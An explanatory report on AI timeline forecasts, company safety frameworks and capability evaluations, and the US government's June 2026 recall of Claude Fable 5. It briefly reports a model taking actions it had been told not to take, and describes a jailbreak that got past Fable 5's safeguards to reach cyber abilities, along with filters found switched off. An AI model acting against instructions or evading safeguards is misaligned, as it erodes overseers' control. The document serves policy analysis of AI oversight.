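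The trend in time horizons is more robust than the estimates for individual models. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. In a later analysis, METR (2026) found that fitting other reasonable curves would lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%. The blog post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that errors in the human task times could move a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

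But a steady doubling time doesn't guarantee steady progress. Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI models. Increasing a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both steps look the same size on the chart.

The larger doubt is whether the tasks resemble real work. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that no model in METR's original study succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks, and argues that this should have been the headline result. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of METR's trend with data OpenAI and Google published on their staff's use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolation gave a horizon of 26.7 hours, while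 the companies' data implied about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. Part of that gap may come from Naam's method, since he inferred the 26.7 hours from a different index of AI ability. But a hundredfold difference is too large to ignore when predicting effects on jobs.

These warnings haven't much reduced the chart's influence. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* recommends it as arguably the best choice for a busy policymaker who has time to follow only one indicator. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) reports that optimists cite it as proof that human-level AI is close, safety advocates as a sign of approaching catastrophe, and chief executives as a reason to change strategy. The journalist Derek Thompson calls METR's analysis "load-bearing" for people who predict that AI is about to take off.

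### The same forecast, different policies

People who expect very capable AI within a few years disagree about what governments should do. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has used such a forecast to argue for two different policies. In January 2025 he wrote that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027, so the United States should tighten its controls on chip exports to China. By September 2026 he was giving rapid progress as a reason to slow down, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks could keep up. The two positions are compatible, because a country with a longer lead can slow down with less risk of losing it.

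*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026), a commentary on his essay, quotes one of his warnings, that a swarm of AI agents might take over the whole internet within "6–12 months". *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"* (Goertzel, 2026) recounts that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk quickly backed the essay, while the White House pushed back.

Others have concluded that America should hurry. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that human-level AI by 2027 was strikingly plausible. He wanted the American government to secure AI labs against spies, take charge of the technology's development and stay ahead of China.

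People use forecasts of slower AI progress to argue against regulation. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times in 2023 that debating existential risk was premature until somebody had a design for a system that could learn as well as a cat. He also called regulating AI research counterproductive. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that AI will transform the economy over decades, and that governments should build resilience instead of trying to restrict who can develop it.

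None of these policies follows from a date alone.

| Policy | Forecast it relies on | What else has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Pause or slow down | Very capable AI soon | Developers won't know how to control it in time, and rivals will slow down too or can't catch up |
| Export controls | Very capable AI soon | The controls delay a rival more than they spur it to build its own chips |
| Race ahead | Very capable AI soon | A rival's victory would be worse than the accidents that haste might cause |
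| Hold off on regulation | Very capable AI much later | Governments will notice the danger early enough to act |

Most of the disagreement is about the last column, and a better forecast of the date would do little to settle it. An argument that goes straight from a time horizon to a policy leaves out this contested part.

### AI 2027 and its readers

The best-known narrative scenario is *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. Its authors included Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Eli Lifland, a forecaster. In the story, AI systems take over AI research during 2027. The plot then splits into two endings, one in which the United States races China and one in which it slows down.

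AI 2027 is partly a forecast as well as a scenario, because its authors presented the story as their best guess. The year in the title was close to the one they thought most likely, but Kokotajlo's median date was 2028 and his co-authors' medians were later. The most likely year can come well before the median when there is a long tail of later possibilities. Readers who remember only the title will think the authors were more confident in 2027 than they were.

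The dates then moved in both directions. By the end of 2025, with a new model, Kokotajlo's median for an AI that could automate coding was late 2029. Three months later the AI Futures Project moved it earlier again. By November 2026 commentators disagreed about whether the original story was too fast or too slow. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, judged that events were several months ahead of the story, since METR had estimated that progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as before. Naam calculated that the story overstated the length of tasks that AI could do at OpenAI and Google by more than a hundredfold. These are different measures, and outsiders can't fully check METR's estimate. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence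 the evaluators found most informative.

Vice President JD Vance is the most senior official known to have read *AI 2027*, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). He discussed it in a New York Times interview in May 2025. When asked whether the government might have to pause AI, he worried that China might not pause too. *AI 2027* presents its racing ending as a warning, but a reader who already saw AI as a contest with China could take it as a reason not to fall behind. There is no public evidence that *AI 2027* changed any of Vance's decisions.

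The AI Futures Project has since become an advocate. In July 2026 it proposed delaying superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, until 2040. Its forecasts therefore call for the same scrutiny as those from AI companies, which have products to sell.

### What would a six-week delay achieve?

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic was delaying the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks. The next day, Lifland (2026) published the AI Futures Project's estimate of the effect in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. In the project's simulation model, the delay postponed dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The main reason to expect a small effect is that much of the work that leads to better models would continue during the delay, because Anthropic did not stop its other research.

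Lifland also gave estimates for "waiting periods", during which a company may not use a new model to develop more capable ones. Amodei had recommended that the law require 60 to 90 days, and said Anthropic would try 14 days.

| Waiting period | Median delay to full automation of AI research | Median delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days, throughout the period of rapid progress | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
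| 60–90 days, for every improved model from January 2027 | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

Sarma and colleagues recommend forecasts like Lifland's, which estimate what a given decision would change. They argue that officials underuse forecasts partly because a bare probability lacks this information. Lifland's estimates suggest that a modest rule about how companies use new models could matter much more than a longer delay to one training run.

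These estimates are weak evidence of how large the effects will be. The model that produced them depends on assumptions about how fast AI will accelerate research, and Lifland described the waiting-period figures as highly uncertain. Nobody can check the two-to-three-day figure directly, because we won't see what would have happened if Anthropic had started training on time. Lifland wants AI research paused as soon as possible, so a tiny estimate for a voluntary delay helps his case that companies should do more. But he also said that the model was probably underestimating the delay by a small amount, and he called the 14-day waiting period "non-negligible". He would have had little reason to volunteer either point if he were steering the result to support his case.

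### Can estimates of extinction risk guide policy?

Sarma and colleagues found that a single team or person usually builds each influential AI forecasting model, and that other researchers have not systematically tried to reproduce the results, look for coding errors or vary the assumptions. The benchmarks that forecasters rely on quickly stop being useful. Nobody can yet tell which forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive are accurate, and forecasters who are well calibrated on short-term questions may not be on this one. Sarma and colleagues still treat the shift towards earlier dates as a robust signal because surveys, prediction markets and models all show it. This agreement may be weaker evidence than they suggest, since they also note that forecasters and AI laboratories share social networks and incentives, which could lead them to make the same mistake.

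Narayanan and Kapoor made a stronger claim in a July 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*.

1. A government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification that they could reasonably accept, especially if the costs are high and fall unevenly.
2. A forecaster can justify a probability by pointing to similar past events, by deriving it from a well-supported theory, or by relying on personal judgement.
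3. There are no past events similar enough to human extinction by AI, and no theory from which anyone could calculate its probability.
4. That leaves judgement, and nobody can show that forecasters have good judgement about events this rare and unprecedented.
5. Governments should therefore not base policy on these probabilities. They should prefer measures that would be worthwhile across a wide range of estimates.

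A calculation shows the difficulty in the fourth step. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 100 unrelated disasters, but the true chance of each is only 0.01%, so she has exaggerated every risk a hundredfold. Probably none of the disasters will happen, but there was a 37% chance of that even if her forecasts had been right, so nobody could detect the error from her record. It would be just as hard to detect if she had understated the risks. Expert opinion doesn't resolve the uncertainty either. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, AI experts' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%, while that of superforecasters, people with excellent records on short-term questions, was 0.38%.

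One reply is that governments already prepare for events whose probability they can't establish. Sarma and colleagues compare AI with a war over Taiwan, which defence planners prepare for without first agreeing how likely it is. This argument works for measures whose burden is small compared with the harm, such as emergency plans, but it is less convincing for a long halt to AI development. As with the Omicron restrictions, a government can't sensibly compare a large, certain burden with a possible harm without some idea of how likely the harm is.

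A more basic reply is that a government can't avoid relying on a probability. If it leaves AI developers alone, it is assuming that the risk is low enough to accept, and the evidence for that is no better than the evidence for a forecast of high risk. Narayanan and Kapoor's answer is their first premise, which puts the burden of justification on the government that restricts people. Someone who thinks that people also deserve a justification before a company exposes them to a serious risk will reject that premise, and no forecast can resolve the disagreement. Their argument is strongest against precise probabilities of extinction and applies much less to forecasts that people can check within a year or two, such as how much computing power companies will buy.

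### Do forecasts change anyone's mind?

Holly Elmore, who leads the campaign group PauseAI US, thinks updates to timelines rarely matter to a robust policy. If a pause would be worth having whether superintelligence were three years away or fifteen, moving the estimate from 2029 to 2028 doesn't affect the case for it. Some proposals are robust in this way. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, for example, propose an international agreement that would halt dangerous advances until development can proceed safely, rather than until a set date.

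A forecast informs a decision only if a different forecast would have changed it. On her view, then, advocates who would want a pause on any plausible timeline are citing a short one to justify their policy. The same is true of people who would want to outpace China, or to leave companies unregulated, whatever the forecast. That doesn't make their policies wrong. Timelines matter more when choosing a method, because a treaty that takes five years to negotiate is of little use against a danger that arrives in two.

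Leicht's *Powerless Predictions* (2025) complains instead that forecasts should shape policy work but mostly don't. He writes that good forecasters and busy advocates work side by side, but almost nobody turns the forecasts into political strategy. He argues that advocates of AI safety in 2023 failed to anticipate that AI's growing economic value would turn governments against them, or that limits based on computing power would become less precise. He wants each organisation to bet on one specific prediction, such as early job losses, and to choose its allies, staff and proposals accordingly. An organisation that bet wrongly might become irrelevant, but he hopes that others would have bet correctly.

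Forecasters have moved closer to policy since Leicht wrote in May 2025. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* considers how the United States could begin with domestic rules while there is no international agreement. IFP, a Washington think tank, records that more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called in July 2026 for the government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research. These are policy agendas, though most are still proposals. Leicht's remedy also has a drawback he doesn't dwell on, which is that an organisation whose survival depends on one forecast has a strong reason to defend it when new evidence contradicts it.

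### Do AI forecasts bring about what they predict?

The best precedent for a self-fulfilling technology forecast is Moore's law. In 1965 Gordon Moore observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, and in 1975 he revised this to every two years. The American semiconductor industry later used the trend as the baseline for its published roadmaps, which helped chipmakers, suppliers and investors plan around the same dates. Sarma and colleagues quote Moore as calling it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", since every company knew it would fall behind if it didn't keep up with the trend. The Dutch sociologist Harro van Lente has described a similar, more general process in which a promise about a technology gradually becomes a requirement that engineers feel they have to meet.

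Even with Moore's law, it is hard to say how much the prediction contributed to progress. Chipmakers already had strong commercial reasons to improve their products, and Moore had to revise his predicted rate once to match their actual progress. They would not have doubled the number of transistors on a chip every month just because an industry roadmap set that target.

The argument that AI forecasts affect progress by attracting investment has two steps, and the evidence for each is limited. The first is that forecasts of fast progress persuade people to spend more on AI. Sarma and colleagues state that optimistic forecasts drive funding, but they don't measure the effect, and investors may be responding to the same advances as the forecasters. The second is that more spending speeds up progress. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) built a model in which growth in time horizons is proportional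 to growth in computing power, and found some experimental support for it. If both steps hold, a forecast that raised investment would make the progress it predicted arrive sooner, and a widely believed forecast of stagnation would delay progress.

The evidence that forecasts increase rivalry is mainly what people say. Vance's worry about China and Aschenbrenner's call for a national project show that people use forecasts to argue for racing. To show that forecasts made anyone race, a historian would need evidence from inside governments that officials spent more or loosened a rule when they would not have without a forecast.

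Prevention is better documented publicly. Amodei warned in September that dangerous capabilities might be 6–12 months away, and in November his company delayed a training run. But his belief about the danger could have led to both, so the published forecast may have had no effect of its own. If Lifland's model is roughly right, the delay was also far too short to make the September forecast wrong. A longer slowdown by several companies could make it wrong, and it would then be as hard to score as any other warning that people heeded.

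## How do AI companies use capability evaluations to defend their decisions?

When an AI company releases a powerful model, it usually defends the decision by publishing the results of tests of what the model can do. But under its safety framework, the company itself normally sets the thresholds, runs most of the tests, judges the results and can change the rules.

### One result, from test to release

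In mid-2026 Anthropic tested whether Claude Mythos 5 could help people develop new biological or chemical weapons. A model crosses the threshold, CB-2, if it could replace one of the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, propose changes to such thresholds. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees elect part of the board.

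Anthropic ran most of the tests itself and used outside specialists for some. The strongest sign of danger came from a harmless exercise. Six pairs, each with a biologist and an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to design a way to protect a crop from an engineered disease. Two of the three pairs with a general biologist beat all three pairs with a plant-disease specialist. In another trial, five three-person teams used the model to plan a biological attack on paper, and every plan had critical gaps.

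Anthropic staff wrote up the findings, colleagues commented, and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision. The company concluded that Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models. It thought the model could probably speed up an expert team and materially improve the team's chances of success. Anthropic therefore released the model to the public as Claude Fable 5, with new filters that pass requests for advanced biology to a weaker model. Vetted researchers could apply to use the full version.

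Anthropic might have released the model in much the same way if it had concluded that the model crossed CB-2. For a model that does, Anthropic's policy commits it to extending its existing protections to a wider range of uses, which the new filters already did, and to advising governments on the most worrying threats. The formal verdict therefore probably made little difference, but the evidence behind it seems to have been important, since Anthropic gave it as the reason for adding the filters.

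Anthropic also treated doubt differently at its two weapons thresholds. It was not fully confident whether Mythos 5 met the lower threshold, which covers helping people with basic training make known weapons, so it assumed the model did. It was also unsure about the higher threshold, but decided the model did not meet it. Stronger evidence that the model fell short of the higher threshold could justify this difference. But gentic.news argues that unclear measurements bias companies towards finding that a model has not crossed a threshold, and suggests adding intermediate warning levels.

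Anthropic must get an outside review of its risk report if a model can automate AI research and the public version of the report leaves out important information. The people who decide whether a model has reached that capability threshold therefore also help decide whether outsiders must check their work. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request a review even if those conditions aren't met.

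### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two main thresholds. A "High" capability could make existing routes to severe harm more dangerous, and a "Critical" one could open up new routes. OpenAI promises not to release a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and to apply safeguards to a Critical model even during development. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, recommends which safeguards are enough. A critic in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objected that the document was not much of a commitment, and that OpenAI had not yet worked out how to respond to Critical capabilities.

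In August 2026, after a few days of preliminary tests, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in an upcoming model called Astra. A model can meet that threshold by, for example, finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. The tests appear to have informed these decisions, because a much lower score would have given OpenAI little reason to interrupt its own work. By mid-November, OpenAI had released a model with the same name, GPT-6.2 Astra.

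Google DeepMind uses "early warning" tests, meant to raise an alert before a model reaches a critical level of capability. If a model sets off the alert but staff judge that it is still far from that level and its risks are acceptable, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) allows them to move the alert threshold. This is sensible if the threshold was set too low, but it also lets the company relax a rule because a model has triggered it. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, found the latest version better than the previous one but still dependent on internal judgement, with little outside accountability.

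All three companies let their rivals' behaviour affect what they require of themselves. Google DeepMind may accept more risk if similar models with few safeguards are already public. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. Anthropic commits to delaying a highly capable model only if it has a clear lead or if all its competitors can show that they have contained the risk. Each rule is reasonable for a company that can't control the others, but together they allow one careless release to weaken the obligations of all three.

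### How the companies changed their rules

Anthropic (2026) keeps a dated list of its revisions, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind (2025) explained theirs in blog posts. These are some of the main changes from 2025 and 2026.

| Date | Change | Company's reason |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Anthropic adds a threshold for help to state weapons programmes, and drops a promise to define each level's tests in advance | Dangerous abilities don't arrive in neat levels |
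| April 2025 | OpenAI moves persuasion out of its framework and reduces its risk levels to two | Other policies cover persuasion, and two levels are clearer |
| May 2025 | Anthropic no longer requires its "ASL-3" security to stop sophisticated insiders | The threats at this level come mainly from large numbers of users |
| September 2025 | Google DeepMind sharpens its critical levels and adds one for harmful manipulation | The strictest measures should go to the gravest threats |
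| February 2026 | Anthropic replaces its promise not to train or release dangerous models without adequate safeguards | If one company pauses alone, less careful ones set the pace |
| April 2026 | Google DeepMind adds lower "tracked" levels | To catch significant risks earlier |
| May 2026 | Anthropic rewrites CB-2 | To match the threat it has in mind |
| July 2026 | Anthropic rewrites its threshold for automated AI research | To detect only accelerating progress |

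In May 2025, Anthropic relaxed its ASL-3 security standard eight days before releasing the first model that had to meet it. The timing looks suspicious, but the company's explanation is plausible. It was worried about many people gaining access to an unguarded model, and thought a trick that defeats the safeguards was more likely to cause this than theft by an employee.

The February 2026 change was much larger. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic had promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. The new version separates Anthropic's own plans from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says the company can't commit to the industry-wide measures alone. Anthropic conceded that the situation it feared, in which careful developers pause and careless ones continue, had not yet arisen. GovAI's *Anthropic’s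 RSP v3.0* judged it better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments the company wouldn't follow, but worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse. A weaker promise doesn't have to mean less caution, since Anthropic delayed a training run in November, after it had dropped the general promise.

The rewriting of CB-2 directly affected the verdict on Mythos 5. The old wording covered any model that could "significantly help" a capable team. Anthropic believed that Mythos 5 could materially increase such a team's chances of success, which sounds like significant help. The model fell short only of the new wording, which requires it to replace scarce experts. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) objected that the new wording ignores other ways a model could help. In Anthropic's defence, it had announced in April that it would probably revise the wording,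 and it restricted Mythos 5's biology capabilities anyway.

In the July change, Anthropic decided that a model has not crossed the AI research threshold if AI only offsets a slowdown in progress. Suppose progress would have fallen to half its usual pace without AI tools, and the tools double it. The threshold isn't met because the overall pace is normal, even though AI is responsible for half of all progress. The company reasons that the threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway improvement, and a steady pace isn't evidence of that. Someone who cares about how much AI researchers depend on AI would set the threshold differently.

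Anthropic's 2026 revisions mostly loosened what it must do about a dangerous model, but required it to tell outsiders more. It now publishes regular risk reports and must disclose when it has removed something from them. These changes are consistent with a company trying to escape its obligations, or with one that had honestly concluded it couldn't make the world safe alone. OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework five months before Google DeepMind added manipulation to its own, so the dangers a framework covers depend partly on the company's judgement.

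### How much does a model help with biology?

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training to make known weapons. It had not established that the model was dangerous. The system card for Opus 4 describes part of the evidence, a trial in which people with that training had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Experts graded the plans, and average scores were 25% for the group with only the internet, 42% for the group with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, and 63% for the group with Opus 4. Each group had eight to ten members.

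Opus 4 raised the score by 38 percentage points compared with the internet, to two and a half times as high. Compared with Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released on the same day without the extra safeguards, it raised the score by only 21 points, to one and a half times as high. The test also measured only written plans, and a good plan doesn't show that its author could carry it out. The laboratory trial described earlier, which tested practical work, found no significant effect.

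The 2026 trials used more expert participants, since the question had moved from known weapons to new ones.

| Trial of Mythos 5 | Participants | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crop protection | Six pairs, all with the model | General biologists against specialists | Two general pairs beat every specialist pair |
| Biological attack plan | Five teams of three, all with the model | Experts' standards for a workable plan | Moderate to high reported uplift, but critical gaps in every plan |
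| New chemical agent | Seven PhD chemists with the model | Three PhD chemists with only the internet | Significant uplift, with errors that needed manual checking |

Anthropic took the crop exercise to suggest that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. But every pair had the model, so the exercise can't show how large that advantage would have been without it. The exercise was also so small that, if specialist knowledge made no difference, two general pairs would take the top two places 20% of the time by chance. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, which suggests an enormous time saving, but nobody checked the estimate by doing the work without AI.

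A trial with only three chemists in the control group can detect only very large effects. Suppose six of the seven chemists with the model had produced a workable plan, compared with one of the three without it. If the model made no difference, a gap at least that large in its favour would still arise by chance about 18% of the time. A company that wanted reassurance could have called such a result inconclusive, but Anthropic treated the evidence as a reason for concern.

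The companies also disagree about the right baseline for measuring uplift. Anthropic compares its models with the tools available in 2023, which keeps small increases from adding up unreported. Google DeepMind's framework lets the company consider models already public, which comes closer to measuring what one more release would add.

Comparisons with human experts involve similar choices. Anthropic tests its models on predicting and designing RNA sequences, a task that 57 skilled people have also attempted. It gave the later Mythos 5.1 two hours of tool use and a million tokens (the units of text a model processes), which would cost about $50 at the public price of Fable 5.1. The human participants had up to three hours, and such specialists cost roughly $150–250 an hour. An attacker who spent more on the model might get a better result than the test recorded.

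### Do the reports support the companies' claims?

In June 2025 Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AI Lab Watch, argued that AI companies' evaluation reports mostly did not support their claims that their models lacked dangerous capabilities. He mainly objected that the companies published scores without explaining why those scores indicated safety. OpenAI's o3 matched or beat the expert baseline on three of four biology tests and did well on the other, yet OpenAI said only that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices. Google DeepMind published six multiple-choice results for Gemini 2.5 Pro without comparing them to human performance. Neither company said what result would have led it to conclude that its model had dangerous capabilities.

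Where Anthropic did give thresholds, he thought some were absurd. In the Opus 4 trial, one of its signs of significant extra risk was a fivefold improvement over the control group. Since that group scored 25%, even a perfect plan could have achieved only a fourfold improvement. (Anthropic's other sign, a score of 80%, was attainable.)

He also accused the companies of weak elicitation. On a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic reported 0.24 for Claude Sonnet 3.7, although METR had got 0.51 from an older model. Anthropic said the scores weren't directly comparable. Google DeepMind's score on its one test of AI research rose from about 0.15 to 0.72 when it recalculated to allow several attempts. He acknowledged that he had picked these examples because they were bad, and that the companies disclosed too little for outsiders to measure the problem systematically.

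One reply was that high thresholds may be reasonable because most tests are short and self-contained. A model can do well on them and still fail at a long project that requires it to remember what it has learned, so tests can overstate its practical usefulness even when elicitation is weak. This argument would be more convincing if the companies had made it themselves and said how much they discounted the test results. Another reader fairly asked who decides what counts as a good evaluation, but a company can explain its reasoning without settling that question.

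Some of the reports have since improved. Anthropic's account of Mythos 5 states which exercise gave the strongest evidence of danger and why the company still judged the model to be below the threshold. But the judgements have become harder to check. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that ruling out that a model had reached its AI research threshold required more subjective assessments than it would like, and it published a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 rather than rely on that judgement alone. By April, Mythos Preview had reached the top of many of the objectively scored tests, so Anthropic had to rely more on noisy trends and its staff's impressions of the model.

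### Results before and after safeguards

Testing a model without safeguards estimates what someone could do with it after stealing it or defeating its filters, while testing it with safeguards estimates what an ordinary user could do. Suppose a model without safeguards raises a novice's chance of completing a harmful task from 10% to 30%, and filters stop 19 out of 20 novices who seek its help. The average chance of success among all those novices is then 11%. A company that reports only the 11% hides how much that figure depends on the filters, and a critic who reports only the 30% leaves out that the filters stop most people from getting the model's help.

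Confusing a model's capability before safeguards with the risk that remains after them can also make a policy change look bigger than it was. Fortune contrasted OpenAI's earlier promise to release nothing above "medium" risk with its 2025 framework, which allows the release of "high risk" models with suitable precautions. The earlier promise applied to risk after safeguards, while "High" in the 2025 framework describes capability before them, so the same model could be medium under the old rules and High under the new ones.

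Even a sound test of a safeguard doesn't show that the safeguard is switched on. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reported that from May 2025 to April 2026 the biological weapons filters did not run on the platforms where contractors gave feedback on Anthropic's models. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms. A setting meant for internal use had disabled both the filters and the record of what they would have caught. Anthropic later searched the conversations with another model, which flagged 1,197 as high risk. All but 62 of these came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate attempts to test its models. During those months, test results without safeguards were a better guide to what these contractors could do than results with safeguards.

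Safeguards also change after a release. *Access versus catastrophe* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic reduced Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% because the filters were stopping too much harmless work. The filters still covered areas such as virology and toxicology. Anthropic had warned at launch that it had put broad coverage ahead of precision, so the change was not a surprise. It made earlier tests of the guarded model out of date, but tests of the unguarded model still applied.

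### Do alarming results sell models?

Leicht argued that developers can use alarming results as advertising, but that if they release the model anyway and nothing terrible happens, people learn over time to ignore such results. He expected opponents of regulation to answer later warnings by pointing out that testers had worried about OpenAI's o1 too.

He argued that if the results showed serious present danger, which he doubted, releasing the models was a scandal and evaluators should have been demanding that companies stop. If the results showed only where the technology was heading, he thought the dramatic presentation was misleading and would make evaluators lose credibility. He wanted each evaluation to end with a clear recommendation, anywhere from "don't release this" to "release it without limits", and to state whether it was about the current model or future ones.

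Claude Mythos Preview was a partial exception to the pattern he described, because Anthropic withheld it from the public over its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company's framework could not have required this on those grounds, because it has no threshold for cyberattacks, an omission Mowshowitz calls odd. For the dangers the framework does cover, Anthropic judged the model's overall risk to be low.

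The charge of marketing has support beyond the publicity. The partners who get access are potential customers, and a company short of computing power might prefer to serve only a few of them. But Anthropic gave up whatever it would have earned from a general release, and the system card contains much that a marketing department would have left out. It reports that the model, in rare cases, took actions it had clearly been told not to take, and that staff discovered oversights late in testing that could have led them to underestimate the model.

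Within about four months, Anthropic released Fable 5, which is based on a more capable model, to the public with safeguards. This doesn't settle the question, because either a cautious company or one that had wanted to sell the model all along would release it once it had suitable protections. Anthropic wrote that it had favoured broad filters "in order to launch Fable more quickly", which suggests that it had both motives.

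Anthropic's claim about the model's ability is easier to test than the company's motive. Software maintainers can check whether a reported flaw exists and whether the model's attack works without trusting Anthropic. If the flaw is real, they have to fix it whatever Anthropic's motive was. Nobody can check a claim about biological weapons this way, because carrying out the plan would be unsafe.

Leicht's fear that people would get used to alarming results fits later events less well. Opus 4, Mythos 5 and Astra all produced worrying results, and each time the company added safeguards or restricted its own work. That is a better response than Leicht saw with o1, but the results rarely stopped a release for long, so people could still come to see a worrying result as a routine step before launch. That would be dangerous if a safeguard then failed unnoticed, as Anthropic's filters did on its contractor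 platforms for eleven months.

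## What evidence do governments ask for before they restrict a model?

Anthropic decided for itself how much evidence of safety it needed to release Claude Fable 5. On 12 June 2026, three days after the release, the US government judged that it had enough evidence of danger to intervene, and the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both models off. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) describes this as the first time the government had used export controls to cut off a commercial AI model already in public use.

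### From release to recall and back

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government of the Fable release several times and that the government had not objected (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*).

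That week, researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, found a "jailbreak" of Fable 5, a way of prompting the model that gets past its safeguards. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did the same day, according to sources familiar with Amazon whom Herrera and Nolan (2026) quote in *The week that changed AI*. By Friday morning, at least five other companies had also called senior officials.

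The two sides describe Friday 12 June differently. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down, with no details of the threat. Shortly after 5 p.m., Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a letter requiring Anthropic to get a licence before it exported either model or gave any foreign national access. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that this applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had cut off everyone.

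Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by Sunday, but the talks ended without a deal on Tuesday 16 June. On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and agencies (Albergotti and Smith, 2026, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*). Meanwhile Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic reports in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the classifier blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. It also says that researchers from the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available again the next day.

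### What each party made of the evidence

Administration officials mostly complained about Anthropic's attitude. One told Fox Business that the company's "recklessness" in responding had led to the order (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that none of this would have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access. A company's attitude isn't evidence of how serious a fault is, though it matters if officials have to trust the company to fix it.

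Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) summarises the account that David Sacks, a White House technology adviser, posted on X the next day. Sacks wrote that a trusted partner had bypassed the guardrails separating Fable 5 from the cyber abilities of Mythos, that the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. He argued that a way to operate a cyberweapon is serious almost by definition. He had been less worried in the spring. Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking* recalls that after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, he suggested the company had a "boy who cried wolf" problem.

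Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* called the jailbreak narrow. The company said that the government had given it only verbal evidence, and that the demonstration it reviewed had found a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. It argued that recalling models over such findings would halt almost all new releases. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company never refused to fix anything.

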